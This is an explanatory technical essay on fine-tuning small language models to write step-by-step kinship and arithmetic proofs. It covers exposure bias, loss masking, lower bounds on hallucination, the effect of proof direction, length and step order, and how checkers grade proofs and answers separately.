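During training, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) points out that a wrong prediction therefore does not affect the next position. During generation, the wrong token stays. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias. If the model wrongly writes that Gregorio is Betty's brother, it has to continue from a false statement, which no training proof does. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes how small early errors can lead to larger ones in this way.

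Exposure bias doesn't undermine the exp(−e) guarantee, even though the loss is computed only on correct prefixes. A generated proof resembles a training proof until the model first writes something that the training data couldn't contain, and the loss already accounts for the probability of that departure. If the departure is an invalid step, no later step can make the proof valid. Later steps can still affect the answer, because the model may recover from a false line or keep relying on it until the end. A departure can also be harmless in itself, such as a true but irrelevant fact. The proof is then still valid, but the model must continue from unfamiliar text and is more likely to make a mistake.

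One way to measure exposure bias is to compare the errors a model accumulates on its own text with those it makes on perfect text. *DistillLens* (2026) does this for small models trained to imitate a larger one. It adds up the divergence between the two models over text the small model generates, subtracts the total the small model would accumulate on the larger model's text, and divides the difference by that second total. If the totals were 3 nats and 2 nats, the excess would be 50%.

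*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) made a similar comparison for models that handle both images and text. On 1,000 held-out responses of more than 100 tokens, the gap between the two kinds of accumulated error widened with length. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) compared a model's predictions after its own reasoning with its predictions after a stronger model's reasoning. The predictions diverged more as the reasoning got longer. This divergence is weaker evidence of error, because two different valid proofs would also lead to different predictions.

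The obvious remedy is to train the model on some of its own output. Scheduled sampling, which *Controllable AI* describes, begins with correct prefixes and gradually replaces them with the model's own. For proofs, it is unclear what the model should learn to write after a false step, since the next line of the training proof may no longer follow. Guidance from a stronger model doesn't fully solve this. *Backtracking When It Strays* found that the stronger model's predictions also become less reliable on the weaker model's text, so the stronger model tends to suppress the weaker model's tokens instead of showing it how to continue.

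Training on imperfect prefixes can even do harm. *S²LMR* (2026) compared it with teacher forcing, which trains on correct prefixes, in a system that retrieves passages from a long document in several steps. The two performed about equally well at the length used in training, but on longer documents the version trained on its own noisy choices got worse noticeably faster. Picking a passage is simpler than writing a proof, so the result may not carry over, but it shows that teacher forcing can be the better compromise.

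### Which tokens should count

Gontier and colleagues computed the loss on entire sequences, so their models also learned to predict stories and queries. The alternative is loss masking, which gives the problem's tokens zero weight in the loss but keeps them in the model's input. This removes log P(x) from the sum and leaves the terms for the proof and the answer.

With a sufficiently large model and enough data, training on the stories as well would make no difference to the proofs, because the model could make each term of the objective as good as possible without making the others worse. A small model has limited capacity, so learning to predict stories may leave less for proofs. Predicting stories may also help, especially in a model trained from scratch, because they contain the same names and relation words as the proofs. Gontier and colleagues don't report a comparison.

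Masking makes the loss easier to interpret. The 20 person tokens are assigned at random, so without masking, the four people in a level-3 story add at least log(20 × 19 × 18 × 17), or about 11.7 nats, to the loss, however well the model is trained. In a total of that size, it would be hard to notice an excess of 0.3 nats in the proof, which is enough to lower the guarantee to 74%.

A second imbalance remains after masking. Florence's proof has 42 words and her answer has six. The query already determines every word of the answer except "granddaughter". If every token has equal weight, the answer makes up a small part of the loss, and problems with long proofs count for more than those with short ones.

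This matters less for the answer than one would expect from the numbers. Words such as "since" and "then" add almost nothing to the loss once the model has learned the pattern, so most of the remaining loss comes from the words that require a decision. The answer also repeats a relation that the proof has already derived, so the model mainly has to learn to copy it.

The imbalance is more of a problem inside the proof. In a 21-word step, only the relation in the conclusion has to be deduced. A model that always got this word wrong and every other word right would have a token accuracy of 95% and no valid proofs. Zhou and Li's 96.37% calls for the same caution, because on an easier set of problems, repeating the most frequent answers from the training set matched 63% of the tokens in the correct proofs.

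One response is to give the important tokens more weight. Zhou and Li tried this in the version of their system where the model only chose operations. All the remaining errors occurred at the last step, so they multiplied the loss for choosing that step's operation by five. The number of accepted proofs fell from 117 to 110, and from 191 to 172 when the model was given the engine's current result. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the smaller drop could easily be chance. Still, extra weight clearly didn't solve the problem, whereas giving the model the missing information did. The weighted loss is also no longer the one in the exp(−e) formula, so a researcher who wants to use the formula has to compute the ordinary loss as well.

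### Would clean data be enough?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of training leads to some invalid outputs even if the data contain no errors. Their argument compares writing a response with the apparently easier task of judging one. Imagine a test in which half the responses are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test: it labels a response valid if it gives the response a probability above a threshold, namely one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

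> error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in the test − (valid responses / possible errors) − δ

Here, δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's own outputs lie above the threshold and how often training examples do.

The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. The model generates each error above the threshold with at least twice the weight that error has in the test. If the model is calibrated, its outputs fall below the threshold as often as the training data do. Valid responses there have too little probability to account for all of those outputs, so errors must make up the rest.

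Training tends to make δ small. If δ were large, the model could reduce its loss just by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. This argument applies to any method that fits a distribution to examples, whether or not it generates text one token at a time.

The inequality is informative only when the test is hard. Kalai and colleagues' main example is arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where no pattern helps predict the answer for a person who isn't in the data. They show that the model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a correction that depends on the size of the dataset. With a million examples, the correction is about 12 percentage points, so the rule of thumb holds only for much larger datasets.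 Kalai and Vempala had derived a similar limit in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for models without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know".

This result is consistent with the exp(−e) formula. A model with no excess loss on clean data makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but note that reaching zero excess loss would take an impractically large amount of data. If a model must get 20% of its outputs wrong, its excess loss is at least about 0.22 nats, since exp(−0.22) is about 0.8.

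The argument about birthdays doesn't establish any minimum error rate on the family puzzles for a model that has learned the kinship rules. In their later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues write that recurring regularities such as grammar don't lead to unavoidable errors. The kinship rules are such regularities, since the same few recur throughout 300,000 training problems, and each story supplies its own facts.

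It does apply if the model can't represent them well. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Such a model can't use an earlier "she" or "he" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the pronoun is too far back. It must therefore get at least half of these cases wrong, however much clean data it is trained on.

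Writing out steps may help a language model. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter before answering and counted them reliably. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign that R1 is the better model for the task.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. A system that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would also be badly calibrated. The kinship format doesn't let a model decline, since every training sequence ends with a definite relation. To change this, a researcher would have to add unsolvable problems, with answers stating that they are unsolvable.

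The other reply questions whether calibration is the cause. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, even an uncalibrated model makes errors with high probability if it produces statements that weren't in its training data, which they call innovation. But the framework assumes that true statements are rare and that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for the family puzzles, where no test proof above level 2 occurs in the training data and the rules still determine which of them are valid.

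## Choosing which proofs to train on: direction, length and order of steps

Training makes a model more likely to write proofs like those in its dataset, so researchers have to choose the form of those proofs. Gontier and colleagues compared four forms that differ in direction and length.

### Four proofs of the same answer

A forward proof runs from the facts in the story to the answer, which logicians call forward chaining. A backward proof (backward chaining) begins with the step that states the answer and then supports it. A short proof contains only the k − 1 steps that a level-k problem needs, while an exhaustive proof also derives other facts that follow from the story. Here are the four forms for Florence's problem, in simplified wording:

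| Form | Steps, in the order the model has to write them |
|---|---|
| Short forward | 1. Gregorio is Natasha's brother and Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, so Gregorio is Betty's grandson. 2. Florence is Gregorio's sister and Gregorio is Betty's grandson, so Florence is Betty's granddaughter. |
| Short backward | 1. Florence is Gregorio's sister and Gregorio is Betty's grandson, so Florence is Betty's granddaughter. 2. Gregorio is Natasha's brother and Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, so Gregorio is Betty's grandson. |
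| Exhaustive forward | 1. Gregorio is Natasha's brother and Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, so Gregorio is Betty's grandson. 2. Florence is Gregorio's sister and Gregorio is Natasha's brother, so Florence is Natasha's sister. 3. Florence is Natasha's sister and Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, so Florence is Betty's granddaughter. |
| Exhaustive backward | 1. Florence is Natasha's sister and Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, so Florence is Betty's granddaughter. 2. Florence is Gregorio's sister and Gregorio is Natasha's brother, so Florence is Natasha's sister. 3. Gregorio is Natasha's brother and Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, so Gregorio is Betty's grandson. |

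CLUTRR's proofs are short and backward because its generator works backwards from the answer. Gontier and colleagues reversed the order of the sentences to get short forward proofs. They wrote a separate procedure to generate exhaustive forward proofs, then reversed those to get the backward version. The exhaustive proofs of Florence's problem include a step that the answer doesn't need, which states that Gregorio is Betty's grandson.

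### Generating an exhaustive proof

The procedure takes the story's facts, the kinship rules and the two people in the query:

1. List the facts and add the inverse of each. "Natasha is Betty's granddaughter" also gives "Betty is Natasha's grandmother".
2. Go through all pairs of facts, skipping any pair that doesn't have exactly one person in common.
3. Arrange the two facts as a chain from A through B to C, and look for a rule that combines their relations. If there is none, try the chain from C to A. If that fails too, move on to the next pair.
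4. When a rule applies, write the proof step and add the new fact and its inverse to the list.
5. Stop when a new fact links the two people in the query.

The program needs the inverses because a story can state a relation in the opposite direction from the one the chain requires. If Gregorio is Natasha's brother and Florence is Natasha's sister, the program has to invert the second fact to form a chain from Gregorio to Florence.

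The pseudo-code that Gontier and colleagues print needs two changes before it works like this. Python copies the list of facts before the loop starts, so the printed loop would never combine a derived fact with another one, a step needed to solve Florence's problem. The code also doesn't check whether it has already derived a conclusion, although every pair of neighbouring relations comes up four times, once for each choice between a fact and its inverse.

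An exhaustive proof for a chain of k relations has at most k(k − 1)/2 steps. The chain has k + 1 people and therefore k(k + 1)/2 pairs of people, and the story already states the relations for k of those pairs. The maximum is three steps at level 3, 15 at level 6 and 45 at level 10, compared with two, five and nine steps for the short proofs. An exhaustive proof may be shorter than the maximum because some pairs of relations match no rule and the program stops once it has the answer. At 21 words per step, a 45-step proof would have 945 words and nearly fill the 1,024 tokens that the small models could handle.

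### Better answers from less valid proofs

Gontier and colleagues trained a separate model on each form of proof and had it write both the proof and the answer for the test problems. They plot the results as curves, so the rankings are easier to read than the exact differences.

| | Templated stories | Crowd-written stories |
|---|---|---|
| Answers: direction | Backward better than forward | Backward better for short proofs, but not for exhaustive ones |
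| Answers: length | Exhaustive better for forward proofs, but not for backward ones | Exhaustive better than short |
| Validity: direction | Forward better than backward | Most proofs invalid |
| Validity: length | Exhaustive better than short | Exhaustive better than short, though most proofs invalid |

Models trained on short forward proofs, which look most like textbook derivations, gave disappointing answers. On templated stories, this was the only proof form with which models failed to answer reliably at levels between those used in training.

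GPT-2 also did better with backward proofs on the crowd-written stories. Pretraining on ordinary text helped it much more with short backward proofs than with short forward ones, as Gontier and colleagues point out in their slides.

Backward proofs thus led to better answers but were less often valid. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Gontier and colleagues called this an apparent contradiction and suggested that only the first step of a backward proof matters for the answer. The paper's explanation is similar. The first step of a backward proof contains the answer, and a model is more likely to get the first step right than the last. A later mistake makes the proof invalid but doesn't change the answer.

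A made-up example shows how both findings can hold at once. Suppose that on level-6 problems, a model gets each step right 95% of the time when it can build on earlier text, but gets the answer right only 85% of the time when it must state the answer first. A forward proof needs five correct steps in a row, so the proof and the answer are both right 77% of the time, ignoring answers that are right by luck. A backward proof starts with the right answer 85% of the time, but the four steps that follow must also be correct, so the whole proof is valid only 69% of the time.

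Gontier and colleagues also think backward proofs are easier to use because of where the relation needed for the final answer appears. In a backward proof, the model can find it in the first step, so its position depends only on the length of the story. In a forward proof it is in the last step, so its position also depends on the length of the proof, and if the proof is longer than any in training, the relation is in a new position.

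The same reviewer wondered why a model couldn't just look at the last sentence before ANSWER. A model that measured distances back from ANSWER could do this easily, but GPT-2 numbers positions from the beginning of the text, and such models have to learn what to do at each position.

Putting the answer in a fixed position may help only small models. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) found that, for larger models, shuffling the lines of a finished reasoning chain lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point when the model only had to extract the answer.

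The position explanation also fits one of the exceptions in the table. Both kinds of backward proof give the answer in the first step, so the extra steps in an exhaustive proof come too late to help the model find the answer. The explanation doesn't account for the results with exhaustive proofs of crowd-written stories, where the backward form lost its advantage.

### Answering first, justifying afterwards

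A model trained on backward proofs in effect answers first and justifies the answer afterwards, even though the ANSWER token comes at the end. Its first step for Florence's problem relies on Gregorio being Betty's grandson, which it hasn't yet derived. At level 6, the model states the answer before writing any of the other four steps. It has to work out the relation internally, as the no-proof control does, and nothing it writes later can improve its first choice.

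Training proofs have to run forward, from the premises to the answer, if the reasoning is to come before the answer. Putting PROOF before ANSWER isn't enough because the proof itself may state the answer early, so a researcher who uses somebody else's dataset should check where in the proof the answer first appears. Even when trained on forward proofs, the model may reach the answer without using the steps.

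Direction also affects how a program must check the proof. Gontier and colleagues accept a premise only if it comes from the story or from a previous step. For backward proofs, "previous" must refer to the logical order rather than the written order, since even a correct backward proof uses a derived fact before deriving it.

### When the answer is too hard to guess

Answering first can fail completely on a harder computation. An, Imani and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training*, taught models to multiply two four-digit numbers and write out the derivation. They used the same steps in three orders:

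- Sequential: the steps in their natural order, then the result.
- Partly reversed: the steps in reverse order, then the result.
- Fully reversed: the result, then the steps in reverse order.

For 2198 × 1589, the sequential derivation splits both numbers into thousands, hundreds, tens and units, multiplies the parts and adds the products in stages. The last step is 3336900 + 155722 = 3492622. A model trained on partly reversed derivations has to begin with that last sum, which is almost as hard as giving the result immediately.

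An and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B models, and trained another Gemma-2B from scratch, on a million multiplication problems. They tested each model on 1,000 new problems. Models trained on derivations in sequential order learned the task far more efficiently. Those trained on partly reversed derivations solved a few problems late in training, and those trained on fully reversed derivations solved none. The model trained from scratch showed the same pattern, so what the other models learned in pretraining can't be the main cause of the difference.

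The paper offers two explanations. One is that a model can't use steps that come after the token it is predicting, which the zero scores support. The other is that the model tries to learn dependencies that don't exist. For example, splitting 2198 into its digits requires only the problem, but a fully reversed derivation puts this step last, so the model may try to predict it from all the preceding text. Models fine-tuned on the sequential order learned this step almost perfectly within 2,500 training steps, while those fine-tuned on the fully reversed order took much longer.

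This is weaker evidence for the false dependencies than it looks. According to the paper, the prompt contained only the problem, so a model trained on fully reversed derivations first had to write a wrong result and several wrong sums. These errors alone could have disrupted the step.

Answering first worked for family relations but not for multiplication, probably because kinship answers are easier to produce. A kinship answer is one of about 20 relations, and a small network can apparently combine several rules without writing anything down. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, which all have to be right.

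In another experiment, An and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20,000 theorems of propositional logic in Lean. Each proof consisted of three to five tactics, which are commands that change what remains to be proved, along with the resulting states. Training on proofs in their original order beat training on reversed proofs by 20 percent on a measure of whether the tactics proved the theorem. The paper's abstract reports a smaller improvement in proof success, 11 percent.

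These Lean proofs run backward by the definition used for the family puzzles, because they start from the theorem and break it into simpler goals. They still work well in that order because the prompt already contains the theorem, so the model doesn't have to guess anything before it begins. But a backward kinship proof starts with a relation that the model still has to find.

An and colleagues recommend that a proof give whatever helps to find a step before the step itself. Mathematicians don't always publish proofs in that order. Take the claim that x² + 4x + 5 is always positive. A textbook might rewrite it as x² + 4x + 4 + 1, then as (x + 2)² + 1, and only then mention that squares are never negative. A student who hears the fact about squares first can see why the rewriting is useful. An and colleagues found such a delayed key idea in 17.3% of the theorems with nontrivial proofs in the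 first two chapters of Gerald Folland's *Real Analysis*. They didn't train a model on rearranged textbook proofs, so the benefit for advanced mathematics remains a conjecture.

### Shuffled steps in a large model

The order of steps also matters for large pretrained models. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on 4,618 long reasoning traces that ended in correct answers. This raised its average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 54.2% to 66.3%. Fine-tuning on the same traces with all their steps shuffled raised the score to only 56.1%.

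Errors in the content of the traces did less harm than putting the steps in the wrong order. The average was still 62.0% when the researchers replaced 70% of the digits in the traces with random ones, and 63.1% when they used traces that led to wrong answers. But corrupting every digit brought the average down to 2.7%.

These results don't justify training on faulty proofs. The model could already do arithmetic, and Li and colleagues scored its answers, not whether its steps were valid. A small model that starts without the kinship rules can learn them only from the training proofs.

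### Choosing among valid orders

A proof can have several possible orders even when every step comes after its premises. In Florence's exhaustive forward proof, the first two steps can swap places because neither depends on the other. Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025), in *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, measured how much the choice of order can matter for small transformers that compute sequences of numbers.

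The first experiments used six tasks in which every number depends on the one before it. In one of them, the model adds an input to the previous number and replaces a negative sum with zero. Models trained on the forward order got at least 99.6% of length-20 sequences fully correct in every task, whereas models trained on the reverse order got at most 9.4%.

Sato and colleagues' other tasks involve several variables that affect one another after a delay, so more than one order respects all the dependencies. They tried four such orders for each of six systems. In a system based on modular arithmetic, the model had a success rate of 100% with two of the orders and 0% with the other two. Placing premises first therefore does not guarantee that the model will learn the task.

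To avoid a full training run for each order, the researchers briefly train a small model on a mixture of all the candidate orders, then pick the order with the lowest loss on new examples. Rearranging the same tokens by a fixed rule doesn't change the lowest possible loss, so early differences in loss mostly reflect how easy each order is to learn.

This method found a good order for five of the six systems. For the sixth, the two leading losses were nearly equal, at 2.46 and 2.48, and the method picked an order with a success rate of 1.4% even though another reached 64.5%. When the losses are this close, it would be safer to train on both orders in full.

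Sato and colleagues developed the method for numerical computation and didn't apply it to natural language. Ordinary sentences contain many predictable words, and language models keep moderate accuracy even when the order is poor. Kinship proofs combine fixed phrases with steps that depend on one another, so a trial run might work for them, but Sato and colleagues didn't test this.

Another option is to train on several valid orders at once. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) does this for logical reasoning by swapping independent steps to create additional training examples. This shows the model that these steps have no fixed order, but it also makes the next step harder to predict, which can be a problem for a small model.

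### Why a longer proof can be easier to learn

Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, studied the predictability and length of training traces together. They trained models with 28.5 million parameters to find the shortest route through a layered network. Each trace listed partial routes and their lengths, followed by the best complete route.

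The most efficient traces worked through the network layer by layer and took 33 steps on average. Depth-first traces followed one route as far as possible before returning to try others, and averaged 58 steps. A third set mixed the two at random and averaged 43. With the same number of training tokens, the depth-first traces led to the best answers, even though they were longer and the model therefore trained on about a third fewer networks. The layer-by-layer traces came second and the random ones third.

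Writing every step of the efficient traces twice made them longer than the depth-first ones, at 65 steps, but slightly lowered accuracy, so length does not explain why the depth-first traces helped. A better explanation is that each depth-first step usually continues the route in the step just before it. Models trained on depth-first traces also predicted the next token with the most confidence.

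Gontier and colleagues suggest that exhaustive kinship proofs are more often valid for a similar reason. A fixed procedure determines which step comes next, while the short proofs reflect arbitrary choices by CLUTRR's generator. The route-finding results make this explanation more plausible. But exhaustive training also exposes the model to longer proofs, with up to 15 steps at level 6, compared with nine in a short level-10 proof. The kinship experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from the fixed order and how much from the longer proofs.

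Random choices in the training data can also cause problems during generation. In one version of the route task, each step had a 50% chance of being ignored and repeated later. With greedy decoding, the trained model got stuck in loops. It wrote 231 steps on average, compared with 65 in training, and found the best route 18% of the time. When Alberghi and colleagues instead sampled tokens according to the model's probabilities, the average fell to 74 steps and the success rate rose to 81%.

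### Models inherit the length of their training proofs

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that writes short solutions has worked out which steps the question needs. They used iGSM, a set of computer-generated school mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check, and trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. One model learned from minimal solutions, which compute only what the question requires. Another learned from solutions that compute every quantity in the problem, in a random order except that each quantity comes after those it depends on.

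On new problems with 15 operations, the model trained on minimal solutions wrote a minimal solution 99.9% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the model trained on full solutions. The second figure overstates how selective that model was, because 37.8% of the problems contained nothing unnecessary to compute. When a problem did contain something unnecessary, the model almost always computed it.

A few minimal examples had a disproportionate effect. When 10% of the training solutions were minimal and the rest computed everything, 73.9% of the model's solutions were minimal. If the model had only matched its training data, the share would have been about 44%, because a full solution also counts as minimal when the problem has nothing to leave out. The researchers used greedy decoding, which may explain the difference. The full solutions come in many random orders, so no single continuation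 of that kind is very likely.

Puduppully and colleagues then tested whether the model trained on minimal solutions adapts to the question. During training, the question always concerned the last quantity in a chain of dependencies, so a model could write minimal solutions by computing to the end. They kept the text of the problems but asked about a different quantity. At 20 operations, the share of correct answers that came with unnecessary computation rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant information, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities belonged to the chain that led to the original question.

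The model had therefore learned to compute to the end of the chain, but this tendency explains only part of its behaviour. After the question changed, its solutions to more than 90% of the problems it answered correctly still had no unnecessary steps.

### Which form to use

Forward proofs are the right choice if the written steps are meant to help produce the answer. They were also valid more often in the kinship experiments, though a small model may answer less accurately when it uses them. Backward proofs suit someone who mainly wants correct answers and can accept a proof that justifies the answer afterward, provided the model can find the answer without writing out steps. They also suit theorem proving, where the conclusion is part of the problem.

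Among forward proofs, exhaustive ones did better than short ones on both answers and validity, for both kinds of story. They are a good default when there are few rules and the problems are small. But the number of steps can grow with the square of the level, so long problems take a lot of compute and may not fit into the model's context.

If a model is trained on exhaustive forward proofs, a program can still shorten its output by tracing back from the answer through the facts it depends on and deleting every other step. This also removes any mistakes in steps that the answer didn't use. Short training proofs are preferable when generation has to use little compute, or when no program can tell which steps depend on which.

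The safest starting point is to order the steps by a single fixed rule that puts premises first. If several rules qualify, a brief trial run of each takes little compute compared with full training. Mixing orders is worthwhile mainly when the model will have to continue proofs started by people or other programs, since those proofs may follow a different order.

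## Checking the proof and the answer separately

Each output contains a proof and an answer, which need to be graded separately. The answer is correct if it matches the one the puzzle generator stored. The proof needs a checker, a program that decides whether the proof is valid independently of the model that wrote it.

### Turning sentences back into facts

The checker of Gontier and colleagues relies on the fixed sentence patterns of their training proofs. It works in five stages:

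1. Cut the output at the delimiters. The sentences between PROOF and ANSWER are the proof.
2. Run the sentence templates in reverse to recover the facts. The last step of Florence's short forward proof becomes two premises, (Florence, sister, Gregorio) and (Gregorio, grandson, Betty), and a conclusion, (Florence, granddaughter, Betty).
3. Reject the whole proof if any sentence doesn't fit a template.
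4. Look up each pair of premises in the kinship rules. A grandson's sister is a granddaughter, so this step passes. If it concluded that Florence is Betty's niece, it would fail.
5. Find out where each premise comes from. It must be in the story or be the conclusion of a previous step.

The test for the answer is simpler. The program turns the first sentence after ANSWER into a triple and compares it with the stored one. If the model wrote that Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, the sentence would be true but the answer would be wrong, because the query is about Florence.

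The checker doesn't need to interpret the story's text, because the generator keeps the relations behind each story as triples. The proofs also follow templates even when the stories don't, so the same program can handle both versions of the data. It must accept some facts that the story doesn't state explicitly, because exhaustive proofs use the inverses of the story's facts as well.

A single false step makes the whole proof invalid, even if the answer didn't depend on that step. This penalizes exhaustive proofs, which derive many side results. However, none of the five stages requires the proof to establish how the two people in the query are related. A model could correctly derive that Florence is Natasha's sister, stop there, and have a valid proof that doesn't answer the question. A checker should add that requirement and specify how to treat an empty proof, which otherwise passes because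 it contains no step that could fail.

### Proofs that use facts before deriving them

The fifth stage causes problems for backward proofs, which use derived facts before deriving them. A checker that checked the sentences in written order would reject Florence's short backward proof at its first line.

It would do the same to every correct backward proof with two or more steps, since the first step gives the answer and depends on something derived in a later step. But the models trained on short backward proofs had a validity of about 87% at level 6, where a proof needs five steps, so the checker can't have applied the condition in written order. The paper doesn't describe what the checker did instead. The simplest method is to reverse the sentences first, since the backward training proofs are forward proofs in reverse.

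A tempting alternative is to collect all the conclusions in the proof and accept any premise that appears among them. This would let circular proofs through. Suppose the model writes:

1. Florence is Gregorio's sister and Gregorio is Betty's grandson, so Florence is Betty's granddaughter.
2. Gregorio is Florence's brother and Florence is Betty's granddaughter, so Gregorio is Betty's grandson.

Both steps follow the rules, and every premise is either in the story or the conclusion of a step in the proof. But each step depends on the other, and neither uses the fact that Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, which is the only link between the children and Betty.

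A safe checker that accepts steps in any order starts with a list of the story's facts. It goes through the steps, approves each one whose premises are both on the list, and adds that step's conclusion to the list. It repeats this until a full pass approves nothing new. The proof is valid if every step has been approved and follows the rules. In the circular example, the checker approves nothing on the first pass and stops.

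### Few valid proofs outside the trained levels

Gontier and colleagues concluded that their models can't write valid proofs of lengths they haven't seen, either above the trained levels or between them. Their plot for templated stories shows roughly these percentages of valid proofs for models trained on levels 2, 4 and 6.

| Training proofs | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
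|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short forward | 51 | 38 | 77 | 8 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| Short backward | 1 | 20 | 87 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Exhaustive forward | 65 | 75 | 78 | 27 | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Exhaustive backward | 34 | 40 | 66 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The conclusion clearly holds above level 6. The best figure at level 7 is 27%, and by level 10 no proof form exceeds 7%. Between the trained levels, the results depend heavily on proof form. Models trained on exhaustive forward proofs usually wrote valid ones at levels 3 and 5, while short backward proofs almost never passed at level 3.

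Difficulty alone can't explain that last result, because a level-3 proof has only two steps and the same model usually got five-step proofs right. A more likely cause is that the short training proofs had one, three or five steps, so none ended after two, and a single unnecessary false step is enough to fail the check. Exhaustive proofs vary more in length within each level, so an unfamiliar length would be less of an obstacle there. Gontier and colleagues didn't break down the failures by type, so this explanation remains a guess.

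### Four possible outcomes

With two separate tests, an output can end in four ways. The table gives an example of each for Florence's problem.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proof | The two steps lead to "granddaughter", and the model repeats it after ANSWER. | The two steps lead to "granddaughter", but the model writes "sister" after ANSWER. |
| Invalid proof | The first step wrongly makes Gregorio Betty's son. The second wrongly makes a son's sister a granddaughter. | The first step wrongly makes Gregorio Betty's brother. The second correctly infers that Florence is Betty's sister. |

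In the lower left cell, two mistakes cancel out, but a model can reach the right answer with an invalid proof in simpler ways. It may leave out a step, or write a backward proof that starts with the right answer and then makes a mistake in supporting it. It can also guess. Always naming the relation that was most common in training for the two people in the query gives the right answer about 7% to 11% of the time.

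The upper right cell seems stranger, since a model that has derived the answer only needs to copy it. But the model can fail to copy the relation when the proof puts it in a position where the model has never had to find it. Or the proof can be valid but stop before it reaches Betty, so the model has to guess.

Both kinds of mismatch, a valid proof with a wrong answer and an invalid proof with a right answer, were common in the kinship experiments. At level 3, models trained on short forward proofs wrote valid proofs for about 51% of problems but gave the right answer to only about 21%, so at least about 30% of all outputs combined a valid proof with a wrong answer. Models trained on short backward proofs answered reliably at level 3, but nearly all their right answers came with invalid proofs.

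Answer accuracy and the share of valid proofs generally don't determine how many outputs fall into each of the four combinations of right or wrong answer and valid or invalid proof. If answer accuracy is a and the share of valid proofs is v, the share of outputs with both a right answer and a valid proof lies between a + v − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and v. With 80% right answers and 70% valid proofs, between 50% and 70% of outputs could have both. A researcher who wants to know how often a right answer comes with a valid proof has to count the four combinations directly.

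### Counting all four cases on school mathematics

Puduppully and colleagues made this count on iGSM, the computer-generated school mathematics problems also used to test the effect of minimal solutions. In one of their examples, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), the number of manatees in a salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the salt marsh has, and a further sentence about walruses in an estuary is irrelevant to it.

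A proof defines one quantity per sentence and gives it a letter. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that the model keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, so every quantity lies between 0 and 22. The example takes five steps:

- The number of ilea per manatee is 18.
- The number of manatees is 3 + 18 = 21.
- The number of salivary glands per manatee is also 21.
- The number of organs per manatee is 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16.
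- The number of organs in the marsh is 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14.

The problem never defines the last two quantities. The solver has to work out that the number of organs in a manatee is its ilea plus its glands, and that the number in the marsh is the number of manatees times the organs in each. The generator records these dependencies in a graph, which specifies the quantities each step must use.

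Difficulty is the number of operations, where each operation sets a quantity to a given value, copies a quantity, adds, subtracts or multiplies. The model trained for 100,000 steps on 512 new problems per step, and all training proofs in this experiment were valid and contained only necessary steps. Puduppully and colleagues tested the model on 4,096 new problems at each difficulty level, always taking the most likely next token.

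Their program first parses the proof and then applies four checks:

- Every letter that a step uses must have a definition earlier in the proof.
- Every step must use exactly the quantities that the dependency graph requires.
- Every equation must be correct modulo 23.
- The proof must end by defining the quantity in the question.

The last check adds the condition that the kinship checker lacks. The second check is stricter than comparing numbers. In the manatee problem, there are 21 manatees and 21 glands, so a model could add the number of manatees, instead of glands, to the number of ilea and still get the right total. The program would reject that step because manatees aren't organs.

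At 15 operations, the hardest level in training, the model did almost everything right. The table shows what happened beyond it.

| Operations | 15 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 4,096 | 4,047 | 3,410 | 3,185 | 2,776 | 2,376 |
| Right answers with invalid proofs | 20 | 256 | 397 | 595 | 750 |
| Share of right answers | 0.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 21.4% | 31.6% |

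Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 58.0%, and the proofs behind the remaining right answers also got worse. Here are all four outcomes at 23 operations:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof | 1,626 | 109 | 1,735 |
| Invalid proof | 750 | 1,611 | 2,361 |
| Total | 2,376 | 1,720 | 4,096 |

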